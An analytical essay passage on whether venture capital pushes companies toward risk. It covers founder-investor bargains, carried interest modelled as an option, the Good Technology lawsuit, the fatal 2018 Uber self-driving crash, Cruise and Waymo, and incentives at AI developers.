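The two legal scholars infer an unwritten bargain from this. *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance*, their short summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes investors offering the founder cash when the company grows, job security when it struggles and a "soft landing" if it fails. A soft landing might be a new job, or a sale to a buyer who mainly wants the staff, which the founder can present as a success. In return, the founder pursues the plan with the largest possible win.

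Neither side could enforce such a bargain in court, so it depends on reputation. Founders Fund, the venture firm led by Peter Thiel, has announced that it does not remove founders. Investors who sue founders later make fewer investments and raise smaller funds, according to research that Broughman and Wansley cite. They also report that about 15% of start-ups first financed between 2004 and 2014 had replaced the founder with an outside chief executive within four years. A study from the mid-1990s had found a rate of 40% within forty months.

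These facts show that investors treat founders gently, but they are weaker evidence that investors do so in exchange for founders taking risks. Investors give the advice that matters in private meetings, which Broughman and Wansley acknowledge they cannot observe. They rely on what investors recommend in public and on a few accounts from founders, such as the head of the insurance start-up Zenefits, who recalled a director telling him to hire five times as many salespeople as he had planned. Funds might also have become gentler because they had too much money to invest in too few good companies. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, list the relaxed attitude to corporate governance among their main concerns about the industry. In a passage quoted by Broughman and Wansley, Lerner and Nanda also ask why funds in a crowded market don't just pay more. One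 possible answer, based on the model, is that a cautious founder may value protection more than a higher price.

### Investors as a brake

In an older and more widely held account, investors supervise founders and keep them in check. Broughman and Wansley call this the monitor model and trace its core idea to Sahlman's *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (1990). The economists Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner developed it further, and Ronald Gilson introduced it to legal scholars in 2003.

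In this account, a fund faces two problems. Before investing, it knows less than the founder about the technology and the founder's ability. Afterwards, the founder may work less hard or spend the fund's money on perks. Financing in stages helps with both. A founder who needs new money every year or two has to show progress to get it, and one who expects to miss the targets is less likely to accept money that will run out so soon. Preferred stock also screens founders, because only a confident founder would agree to be paid after the investors. Board seats let the fund watch the company between rounds and replace the founder if it has enough votes.

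Sahlman and Gilson both noticed that ranking behind preferred stock gives founders a reason to gamble. They regarded this as a danger that close supervision had to contain. They therefore disagree with the view that investors want founders to gamble, though the two accounts largely agree on the arithmetic of preferred stock.

A small change to the model shows why an investor might not. Keep the safe plan, but let the two good endings of the risky plan bring only $34 million and $94 million. The risky plan now averages $32 million, a million less than the safe one, so it destroys value. The founder, standing behind the preferred stock, still chooses it:

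¼ × (√0 + √4 + √0 + √64) = 2.50, against 2.41 for the safe plan

On the same terms as before, the early investor's average return falls from $10.1 million to $7.4 million, which gives the investor a strong incentive to sit on the board and stop the founder.

The best evidence for the monitor account comes from *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend), which studied what happened when a new airline route shortened the journey between a venture firm and a company it had already backed. Because the firm had chosen the company before the route opened, better selection could not explain a later improvement. The data covered almost 23,000 American companies between 1977 and 2006 and included 1,131 investor-company pairs whose round trip became shorter, by about two hours on average.

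The companies' patents rose by 3.1% and citations per patent by 5.8%. The probability of a stock market listing or a substantial acquisition rose by 1.4%. The results held after adjusting for local booms, which might have increased both flights and inventions, and they came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the supervision. In a separate survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90% agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often.

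This is good evidence that investors' attention helps companies, but it does not show that attention makes companies more cautious, because patents and listings measure success. An investor who visits every month could be catching mistakes or urging the founder to grow faster, and either might lead to more listings.

The decline of supervision is equally hard to interpret. *Venture Capital in a Time of Turmoil* (2024) reports that investors used to replace managers often, but that this has changed dramatically over the past decade. Broughman and Wansley connect that change with a series of reckless start-ups and interpret it as a bargain between investors and founders. But recklessness would also increase if investors used to restrain founders and then stopped. The investors in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, took no board seats, which looks more like absent supervision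 than pressure to gamble. A better test would be to compare similar companies under strong and weak investor control. The companies that investors control most tightly should have the widest spread of results if investors push for risk, and the narrowest if they restrain it.

### What carries over to AI companies

The model leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose the risky plan also carried a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $2 billion. The average harm would be $20 million, more than the $17 million the plan adds to the company's average value, so society as a whole would be better off with the safe plan. The sums above would change only if the company expected to pay for the harm, and it could pay only a small part of the $2 billion, since it is worth $150 million in the best outcome. However, the model also leaves out any harm from the safe plan, so it shows no link between the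 founder's commercial risk and danger to the public.

The assumption that the founder will be cautious is fragile. Suppose everyone holds common stock, as before, but the founder has $100,000 in savings. With the early investor holding the 43.5% stake that the model implies, the founder's utility is 3.29 for the safe plan and 3.34 for the risky one, so the founder chooses the risky plan without any inducement. The founder originally chose the safe plan because of the prospect of ending up with nothing, which the savings remove.

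A more cautious founder needs more savings before choosing the risky plan. If utility is the cube root of wealth, a variation that Broughman and Wansley mention, a founder with $1 million in savings still prefers the safe plan, but one with $2 million prefers the risky one. Broughman and Wansley would reply that a founder whose shares are worth hundreds of millions on paper usually wants to sell some of them. That is plausible, but wanting to protect a fortune is a weaker reason than fearing poverty to turn down a plan with a much higher average payoff.

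Several founders of AI companies don't fit the model's description. Elon Musk was already one of the richest people in the world when he founded xAI in 2023. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that year that he had no equity in OpenAI, and preferred stock can't change the incentives of a chief executive who owns no common stock. Anthropic's founders kept going even though many venture firms turned them down. These are anecdotes, and the firms that declined may have objected to the price rather than the risk. Still, these cases suggest that some founders were at least as willing to gamble as their potential investors.

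If so, the bargain is unnecessary, and investor pressure explains little of what these companies do. Investors could still increase risk by choosing whom to finance. Broughman and Wansley doubt that funds can rely on bold founders alone, because this would exclude too many promising companies and because most start-ups have several founders, some of them cautious. That objection is weaker in frontier AI, where funding is so concentrated that a fund needs to find only one or two founders who need no persuading.

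Preferred stock also gives founders less reason to gamble as a company becomes more valuable. In the model, if the safe plan reliably ended at $40 million, the founder's side would keep $20 million after repaying the investors. That is more than the $14.9 million the gamble is worth, so the founder would choose the safe plan. Even if every dollar that Anthropic had raised by September 2026 carried a right to repayment, the total would have been only about 13% of the company's valuation in May, so its founders would have kept a large sum in almost any sale. Repayment rights normally end when a company lists on the stock market, because its preferred shares convert into common stock.

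A newer AI developer that has raised $1 billion and fallen behind is much closer to the start-up in the model. If a buyer offers $800 million, the investors are entitled to all of it, and the founders get nothing unless someone pays them a bonus for agreeing, as the Trados board did for its executives. The founders would do better with almost any plan with some chance of making the company worth more than $1 billion. The investors would have a stronger financial reason than the founders to stop and sell.

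## Good Technology and the fund manager's share of profits

Investors with a right to be repaid first have a reason to accept a mediocre sale, as the Trados investors did. At Good Technology, a mobile security software company, venture investors with the same kind of right turned down a sale and held out for more. The lawsuit that followed raised the question of whether carried interest, the fund manager's share of profits, can make a manager want a gamble that costs the fund money on average.

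### The exits the board considered

In March 2015, Good was preparing to list on the stock market when the software company CA offered $825 million for it. Broughman and Wansley recount that the board expected a listing to value Good at $1 billion to $1.2 billion and dismissed the offer. In April, Good reported disappointing quarterly results, and the board postponed the listing. Good was running short of cash and had to repay $85 million of debt in March 2016.

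Venture investors held six of the nine board seats, but they disagreed about when to sell the company and at what price. Bandel Carano of Oak Investment Partners said he would not sell for less than $1.5 billion. Good's chief executive, whose stock options would pay off only at a high price, sided with him. Russell Planitzer, whose fund held both preferred and common stock, urged the board to find a buyer before it was too late. *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Bracegirdle, 2018), a court filing on Planitzer's behalf, states that he would have voted for any price above $750 million. The board's majority told Good's bank, J.P. Morgan, to discuss a sale with only a few potential buyers.

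Good never went public. In September, BlackBerry agreed to buy it for $425 million, when, according to one director's email, Good could not have paid its staff the following week. By the plaintiffs' figures, about $300 million remained for shareholders after debts and expenses, with about $250 million going to preferred stock and about $40 million to common stock. Common shares valued at $4.32 a year earlier were worth 44 cents, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Good Technology Wasn't So Good for Employees* (2015).

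### What the shareholders alleged and what the court decided

Common shareholders sued the directors, their venture firms and J.P. Morgan. They alleged that the directors had delayed the listing and ignored possible buyers out of self-interest, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *After Settlement By Director Defendants Of Merger-Related Fiduciary Duty Breach Claims* (2017). Citing an expert report by the legal scholar Jesse Fried, Broughman and Wansley say the shareholders accused the venture directors of refusing an exit because it would have returned too little for their firms to earn any carried interest. Broughman and Wansley describe the refused exit as a listing in a footnote but as a sale in their main account.

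In May 2017 Travis Laster, the judge who had decided Trados, refused to let the defendants seek a judgment without a trial. He wrote that there was evidence that the directors' economic interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the side opposing such a judgment, so Laster's ruling meant that the claim deserved a trial and did not establish that it was true.

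The defendants settled before trial, J.P. Morgan for $35 million and the others for $17 million, so no court decided whether carried interest had influenced anybody. Montgomery (2018), in *Good Tech Board Strikes $17M Deal In BlackBerry Merger Suit*, reported the $17 million settlement a year after a joint deal had broken down. When the case reached the Delaware Supreme Court in *Planitzer, et al. v. Marbek Revocable Trust, et al* (2019), the only remaining dispute was whether Planitzer could share in the settlement money, and he lost.

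ThinkAdvisor offers another explanation for the board's choice, which is that the venture investors held preferred stock that protected them if the price fell. That protection had limits. *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Friedlander, Gorris and Baron, 2018), a filing for the shareholders, quotes a director who said that a sale in May would have returned more than twice what the director's firm had invested, while BlackBerry's price returned only the original investment. The director blamed "venture investors that wanted a 10x".

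Optimism is another possible explanation. Some employees turned down offers of about $3 a share in early 2015, and others bought shares in August at $3.34, though they had little idea that an outside appraiser had valued the common stock at about 88 cents. None of them stood to earn carried interest. Planitzer's dissent is better evidence that incentives mattered. He and his fund owned more than 6 million common shares, and the plaintiffs dropped their claims against him because, they said, he did not share the other venture directors' conflicts. But he was only one director, and he may have dissented because he better understood how little cash was left.

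In *A Decade of Trados*, Cable (2023) classifies Good as a "reverse Trados" because its directors allegedly held on too long rather than selling too soon. Their gamble on a better price hurt employees and other common shareholders, but it did not endanger the public.

### Carried interest as an option

A call option is a right to buy something later at a fixed price, known as the strike price. Its holder profits if the thing turns out to be worth more than that, and lets the option lapse if it is worth less. Carried interest works like a call option on a fifth of the fund, with a strike price equal to the capital that fund investors must get back first. If a fund raised $100 million and ends up with V million, the manager receives

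20% × (V − 100) if V is above 100, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the manager can choose between a sure $120 million and an even chance of $40 million or $180 million. The gamble lowers the expected total to $110 million. The sure result pays the manager 20% of a $20 million profit, or $4 million. The gamble pays nothing half the time and 20% of $80 million the other half:

½ × 0 + ½ × 16 = $8 million

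The manager's expected share doubles from $4 million to $8 million. Fund investors would have received $116 million for certain and now receive $102 million on average. Of their $14 million expected loss, $4 million goes to the manager and the other $10 million is a fall in the total expected payout.

The manager would still be tempted at much worse odds. If the chance of reaching $180 million were only one in four, the expected total would be $75 million, but the manager's expected share would be $4 million, the same as from the sure result. At any better odds, a manager who cared only about expected carried interest would take the gamble.

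Some contracts also set a hurdle, a minimum return that fund investors must receive before the manager earns a share of the profits above it. If the hurdle raised the threshold to $120 million, the manager would earn nothing from the sure result and an average of $6 million from the even gamble. The Good shareholders alleged something similar, that the exit was profitable but too small to pay the managers.

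But managers usually earn carried interest on the fund as a whole, so the price of one company matters in this way only if the fund is near its threshold. Broughman and Wansley cite internal documents in which Good's venture investors worried about having to report a lower value for the company. They may have worried because their fund was near its threshold or because they feared looking worse than other firms.

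### When the incentive fades

Now suppose the same $100 million fund already holds a very successful investment, so every result in the example is $400 million higher. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Sure total | Even chance of | Average of gamble | Manager's share if sure | Manager's average share from gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 120 | 40 or 180 | 110 | 4 | 8 |
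| Far above it | 520 | 440 or 580 | 510 | 84 | 82 |

The second gamble also loses the fund $10 million on average, but the manager now bears a fifth of that loss. Both possible results are above the threshold, so the manager gains or loses 20 cents for every dollar the fund gains or loses. A manager who also dislikes risk would have a further reason to refuse, with $84 million to protect instead of $4 million.

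Many older funds are close to the second position. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2025) found that the median venture fund raised in 2017 was worth 1.95 times what its investors had paid in. Such a fund would have to lose about half its value before the manager's share reached zero.

Phalippou (2025), in *The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers*, provides a broader check using more than 12,000 funds. If one fund gains $80 million and another loses $60 million, a 20% share of the first fund's profit is $16 million. That is 80% of the funds' combined profit of $20 million, because the managers don't share the loss. If large losses were common, carried interest across the industry would therefore be much higher than the contractual rate. Phalippou found that it came to 18% of investors' profits, against a contractual average of 19%. Hurdles lower that figure a little, and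 private capital includes many funds with steadier results than venture funds. Even so, carried interest has behaved more like an ordinary share of profits than the option argument implies.

For funds with large AI gains, the option gives the manager little extra reason to gamble. Staking Menlo's $25 billion Anthropic holding on an even chance of doubling it or losing it all would raise the expected carried interest only from $4.8 billion to $4.9 billion, because the manager avoids only a share of the loss of the original $1 billion. Even a manager indifferent to risk would refuse an all-or-nothing gamble that lowered the stake's average value by more than 2%.

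One large winner also changes the manager's incentives at the other companies in the fund. Notable's Anthropic stake alone puts the US part of its fund in profit. As long as Anthropic's shares keep their value, a loss at any other US company in the fund reduces the manager's carried interest, just as a gain increases it.

However, each new fund gives the manager a new option. Menlo has no Anthropic gains from 2023 to protect in its new $3 billion fund, and its carried interest from that fund depends on what it buys next. The incentive to gamble should therefore be strongest at companies held by young or struggling funds, and these companies probably include many of the newer AI developers. The manager would also need enough influence to make a company take the gamble. Venture investors had a majority on Good's board, but each venture investor in Anthropic has only a small stake.

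### What restrains a manager

The option calculation covers one fund, but managers hope to raise several. In *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?*, Buchner and Wagner (2017) modelled the pay of private equity managers over time. They found that managers who consider only their pay from the current fund have an incentive to take excessive risk. When managers also consider later funds, the incentive depends on their skill, and skilled managers have a reason to reduce risk. Broughman and Wansley cite the paper to support the option argument, but the finding about later funds limits that argument. The paper's subjects include buyout funds, though, and caution may be less attractive to venture managers because their funds depend on rare wins.

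The earlier example shows how this restraint could work. Suppose a next fund is worth $10 million to the manager, who can raise it only if the current one at least returns its capital. The sure result is then worth $4 million plus $10 million, or $14 million. The gamble is worth $8 million plus half of $10 million, or $13 million, so the manager chooses the sure result. The $10 million figure is plausible, because a 2% fee on another $100 million fund would bring in up to $20 million over ten years. *Private Equity Incentive Contracting and Fund Leverage Choice* notes that earlier research found that pay from future funds matters more than direct pay from current ones.

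Reputation can also favor the gamble. If fund investors would back the manager again only if the total reached at least $150 million, the sure result would be worth $4 million and the gamble would still be worth $13 million. Carano testified that success in venture capital is a matter of "relative performance" against funds that started in the same year. A manager who believes that may see little difference between a mediocre result and a bad one.

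A clawback is a fund manager's promise to return carried interest that later losses show to have been too high. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of two companies and sells the first for $90 million. The manager takes 20% of the $40 million profit, or $8 million. The second company then sells for $20 million, which reduces the fund's total profit to $10 million and the manager's share to $2 million. The clawback requires the manager to return the other $6 million. Without it, the manager would in effect hold a separate option on each company, and those would be worth more than one option on the whole fund. A clawback can reduce the manager's share to zero, but it does not make the manager pay for the fund's losses.

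Managers do share losses on the money they invest themselves. *Fund ownership, wealth, and risk-taking* (Bienz, Thorburn and Walz, 2023) studied private equity funds in Norway, where personal wealth is public. Managers with larger stakes in their funds chose companies with less risky cash flows, though they also used more debt to buy them. The sample was small, at 62 companies and 20 funds according to Private Funds CFO's *GPs with more skin in the game make safer bets*. *Ownership, wealth, and risk taking*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the effect appeared mainly when the researchers measured the stake relative to the manager's wealth.

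A manager's own stake in the fund has to be very large to offset the gain in carried interest by itself. In the $100 million example, a manager who was indifferent to risk would need to supply nearly 29% of the fund before losses on that money cancelled the gain. A much smaller stake could restrain someone who had put most of their savings into the fund, but it would hardly affect a partner already worth billions.

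Laster's ruling in Trados adds a legal restraint by requiring directors to put common shareholders' interests first. In *Does Trados Matter?*, Cable (2019) asked Silicon Valley lawyers whether the case had changed their advice, and summed up the answer as "a resounding sort of". The duty favours caution when common shareholders have a lot to lose, as Good's did at $825 million. But they have nothing to lose when a company is worth less than its preferred stock is owed, and the legal scholars William Bratton and Michael Wachter argue that the duty would then force directors to gamble.

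### Fees on very large funds

Managers also earn fees that do not depend on results. Dash (2026) points out in *VC isn't VC anymore*, a polemical essay about the largest venture firms, that a 2% annual fee on $50 billion is $1 billion a year, whether the companies succeed or fail. Over ten years, that could reach $10 billion, as much as the manager would earn in carried interest if the $50 billion doubled. Carried interest, which rewards gambling, is therefore a smaller part of the manager's pay than the 20% figure suggests.

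A guaranteed fee does not by itself reverse the choice in the earlier example. If $20 million is added to both options, the manager chooses between $24 million and $28 million, and the gamble still pays more on average. But a firm that earns most of its income from fees has a valuable business to lose if a disastrous fund drives its investors away. It also earns more by managing more money, which gives it a reason to finance companies that can absorb billions of dollars quickly, even when their prospects are no more variable than those of smaller companies.

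## Uber's self-driving cars and the harm to people outside the deal

The gamble at Good Technology cost shareholders and employees money. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who had no stake in the company or contract with it. Uber, founded in 2009 to match passengers with drivers, was still private and had raised billions of dollars from venture funds and other investors. Its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people. The crash shows how a company's haste can endanger strangers, though it is harder to trace that haste to the investors.

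### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph under the control of Uber's software, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later reconstructed the approach from the car's own data. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

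| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
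| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but two features of the software kept it from predicting her path. It estimated an object's direction partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. It also was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and trained for them with motorized dummies.

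At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it was too late to do so, and the only option left was to brake harder than Uber's design permitted. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no warning during that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

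A rough calculation suggests what the lost second was worth. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Police tests found that it could slow by 9.0 metres per second every second on that road. Its stopping distance was therefore

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 metres, or 68 feet

Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at perhaps 15 mph, a speed pedestrians usually survive.

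The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but a British research centre got a similar result on a test track. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on.

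Uber's engineers had reason to fear sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Braking hard for a hazard that isn't there makes such collisions more likely. But holding back the brakes was safe only if the person in the driver's seat was paying attention.

### One operator and no second check

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

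It also blamed Uber for expecting too much of a lone human monitor. People pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails, a tendency called automation complacency, and Vasquez had completed the route 73 times. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez. The unit had no safety department, and its head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in that field.

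Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each car to record problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that two drivers could log.

The money Uber saved on operators looks small. It employed 254 of them at its Tempe centre. If each cost $60,000 a year, doubling their number would have added about $15 million to the budget of a unit that was spending at least $600 million. Driving more miles sooner was probably the bigger attraction, since hiring and training hundreds more people would have taken months.

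### Who was in a hurry?

The NTSB's report contains little about schedule pressure beyond Uber's wish to run more test cars. The rest of the evidence comes from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and unnamed employees. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Autofile reported that local managers wanted to give Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a "glitch-free ride" on a visit planned for April. The test fleet passed one million miles by September 2017 and two million by December, according to CityLab (2018).

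Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close it. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a plan for a year-end demonstration that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The timing is suspicious, and an employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. But the engineers wrote in their email that they were doing it because abrupt moves would endanger other drivers.

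The evidence on bonuses is clearer. Some employees earned them for reaching milestones quickly, and Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". A company that counts miles driven without human help gives its operators a reason not to intervene. Uber said that it had abolished the milestone bonuses and that only a few people had received them.

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed top management a warning about frequent accidents, according to *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018). *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) dates the warning to only days before Herzberg's death, which left little time to act.

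In these accounts, the documented pressure for haste came from executives protecting their project and from rivals that were ahead of Uber. None of the accounts describes an investor demanding more miles or fewer operators. Investors did have a strong influence on Uber at the time, and a plausible motive for haste. Several venture firms had forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017, and that October the board agreed to aim for a stock market listing by 2019. A convincing self-driving programme would have made the shares easier to sell.

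### Who paid

Herzberg died, and her husband and daughter settled with Uber for an undisclosed amount. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. At $600 million a year, its self-driving unit would have spent about $450 million in that time, though not all of it was wasted because the engineers kept working. Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid off the staff there. When testing resumed, it put two people in every car, limited the speed to 25 mph and monitored drivers' attention in real time.

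The investors fared much better. In April 2019, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber went public the following month and was worth about $76 billion at the end of its first trading day, according to Broughman and Wansley. Even a $100 million settlement would have been 0.13% of that.

A month after the crash, Khosrowshahi said that Uber was "absolutely committed" to self-driving cars, according to Automotive World. In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor, and invest $400 million in Aurora in exchange for about a quarter of the company. The deal reportedly valued the unit at around $4 billion, a little over half its 2019 valuation. The outside investors took a substantial loss on paper. The crash may have contributed to it, as may high costs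 and slow progress.

The case supports only part of the charge's third claim. An outsider suffered a loss that no payment could undo, but Uber could easily afford to compensate one family, so limited liability did not shield its shareholders from the cost. The damages may also have been too small to justify much caution in a business that hoped to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

### Growth at any cost

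Broughman and Wansley link venture capital to four risky strategies and use Uber to illustrate several of them. Their signs of unusual risk are large losses, departures from accepted management practice and a higher chance of legal penalties.

Blitzscaling means growing at top speed. Reid Hoffman, the venture investor who coined the term, advises founders to release products that embarrass them and to "let fires burn", which means ignoring problems that don't threaten the company's immediate survival. As an example of blitzscaling, he says Uber's managers asked new engineers to name their three best former colleagues, then sent those people job offers without interviews.

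Another strategy is to expand while losing money on every sale. If a ride costs $12 to provide and the passenger pays $10, a company that sells 100 million rides loses $200 million, and a modest profit later will not make up for it. A founder would normally fix the price or the cost before growing. A venture fund may be less worried, because a modest profit would not have helped it much. The losses also keep the founder dependent on investors for more money.

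Startups may also knowingly sell a product of doubtful legality and try to become "too big to ban" before regulators act. Uber took this approach to local taxi rules. The gamble failed for Aereo, which let customers watch broadcast television online and went bankrupt within months of losing a copyright case at the Supreme Court in 2014.

The fourth strategy, which Broughman and Wansley call venture predation, is to price below cost to drive out rivals. Investors can profit even if the company never recovers its losses, provided they sell their shares to people who believe it will. Uber used this strategy against taxi companies and then Lyft.

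The Tempe crash is most directly relevant to blitzscaling. Uber put immature software on public roads, neglected simulation and did little to manage the risk of an inattentive operator. Hoffman might object that his advice suits websites better than cars, and he does accept that fields such as synthetic biology need tighter controls.

The self-driving programme mattered so much to Uber because the company was selling rides at a loss, and self-driving cars would have removed drivers' pay from the cost of a ride. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once mocked startups that defended their losses by promising to "replace all our human labor with robots", but Uber was seriously trying to do this. The price war with taxis and Lyft added to the losses but had no direct part in the crash.

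Lawbreaking played a smaller role in Herzberg's death than Uber's reputation suggests. In December 2016, Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without the required state permit. One ran a red light, which Uber at first blamed on the human operator, and California stopped the tests. Arizona, however, required no application, so Uber could test there without breaking the law. In a company document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, Uber gave the Phoenix area's "favorable regulatory environment" as a reason for testing there. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to Herzberg's death.

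### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

If venture ownership made Uber reckless, competitors with different owners should have been more careful, and at first sight they were. Cruise, which General Motors had bought in 2016, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019). Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that its cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California before a human had to take over, while Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but a gap of more than 400 to 1 is too large to dismiss.

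Deaths are a worse guide to a fleet's safety than the number of operators and the state of the software. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If Uber's fleet had driven three million miles and was as safe as those drivers, it had about a 3.5% chance of at least one death. Waymo had driven about five million miles, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 94% chance of covering that distance without a death. Uber's fatality and Waymo's lack of one are therefore weak evidence about which company was safer.

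Cruise's later history makes ownership look less important. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's first report to federal safety regulators left out the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permits. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. Lawyers hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. *Hailing a Fleeting Moment* (Zarsky, 2026) presents Cruise's exit as a victory for newer firms over the older car industry.

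By then Cruise and Waymo had similar owners. An essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022) classes both as "venture carveouts", private companies controlled by a public parent but partly owned by employees and outside investors. Cruise's outside investors included Honda, Microsoft and SoftBank. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, from investors including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. A company with this kind of ownership could therefore behave as either Cruise or Waymo did.

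In *Moonshots*, Wansley (2023) argues that outside investors supply "patient capital" that protects such projects from stock market pressure for quick results. This seems to conflict with the claim in Wansley's work with Broughman that venture investors push companies toward risk. The claims can both be true if investors' effect on a company depends on how long they can wait and how much else they own, rather than on whether they are private. A ten-year fund with one promising company faces different pressures from a carmaker and a large asset manager that share a long project.

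Competition explains part of the pattern better than ownership does. Uber and Cruise were both trying to catch Waymo, which had begun as a Google project in 2009, and a company that is behind has more to gain from a shortcut. But being behind doesn't force managers to leave safety videos unwatched or give regulators an incomplete account. Management seems to explain those failures more directly than competition or ownership. Waymo's head start did come partly from its ownership, because Google could pay for years of work out of its advertising profits. Three companies are too few to separate the effects of competition, management and ownership.

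### Do venture-backed companies harm outsiders more often?

Larger studies could in principle separate them, but there is little research on physical harm. The most careful comparison, by Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *Venture Fraud*, concerns fraud at newly listed companies that faced shareholder class actions. Fraud at a private startup may go unnoticed for years, so comparing companies exposed to similar lawsuits makes the chances of detection more equal. Venture-backed companies were more likely to have committed fraud than the others, especially after 2010, when investors were becoming friendlier to founders.

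The researchers also tried to predict which startups would commit fraud before going public. Fraud was more likely when founders had strong control rights, while founders' personal characteristics made little difference. This finding is equally consistent with Broughman and Wansley's bargain and with the older view that investors restrain founders. Investors are often the main victims of such fraud, so it is an imperfect proxy for harm to people outside the deal.

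Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding* describes another study, which found that venture-backed companies had worse records on social responsibility than other companies. Their records improved over time, but more slowly. These records cover more than fraud, but they may combine workplace conduct, environmental policy and much else, and they do not show how many people a company injured. Venture funds also choose unusual companies, so the investors may not have caused the difference.

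The evidence that venture-backed companies injure more outsiders than comparable companies is therefore thin. Self-driving cars would be a good place to look for more, because 62 developers held California testing permits in 2019 and the state required them to report each year how often their systems disengaged. But those reports could be misleading because, as the NTSB noted, a developer can report fewer disengagements by letting its software keep driving in situations where a more cautious system would hand control to a human.

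## The Bestfoods ruling and what limited liability does to precaution

Uber could easily afford to compensate Elaine Herzberg's family. A smaller company that causes a larger disaster may run out of money first, so its owners have less to lose from the disaster than its victims do. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998) let economists test whether this makes companies less careful. It reduced what parent companies might owe for their subsidiaries' pollution, but only in some parts of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used that difference to study how chemical plants and other factories responded.

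### Why larger damages may not buy more care

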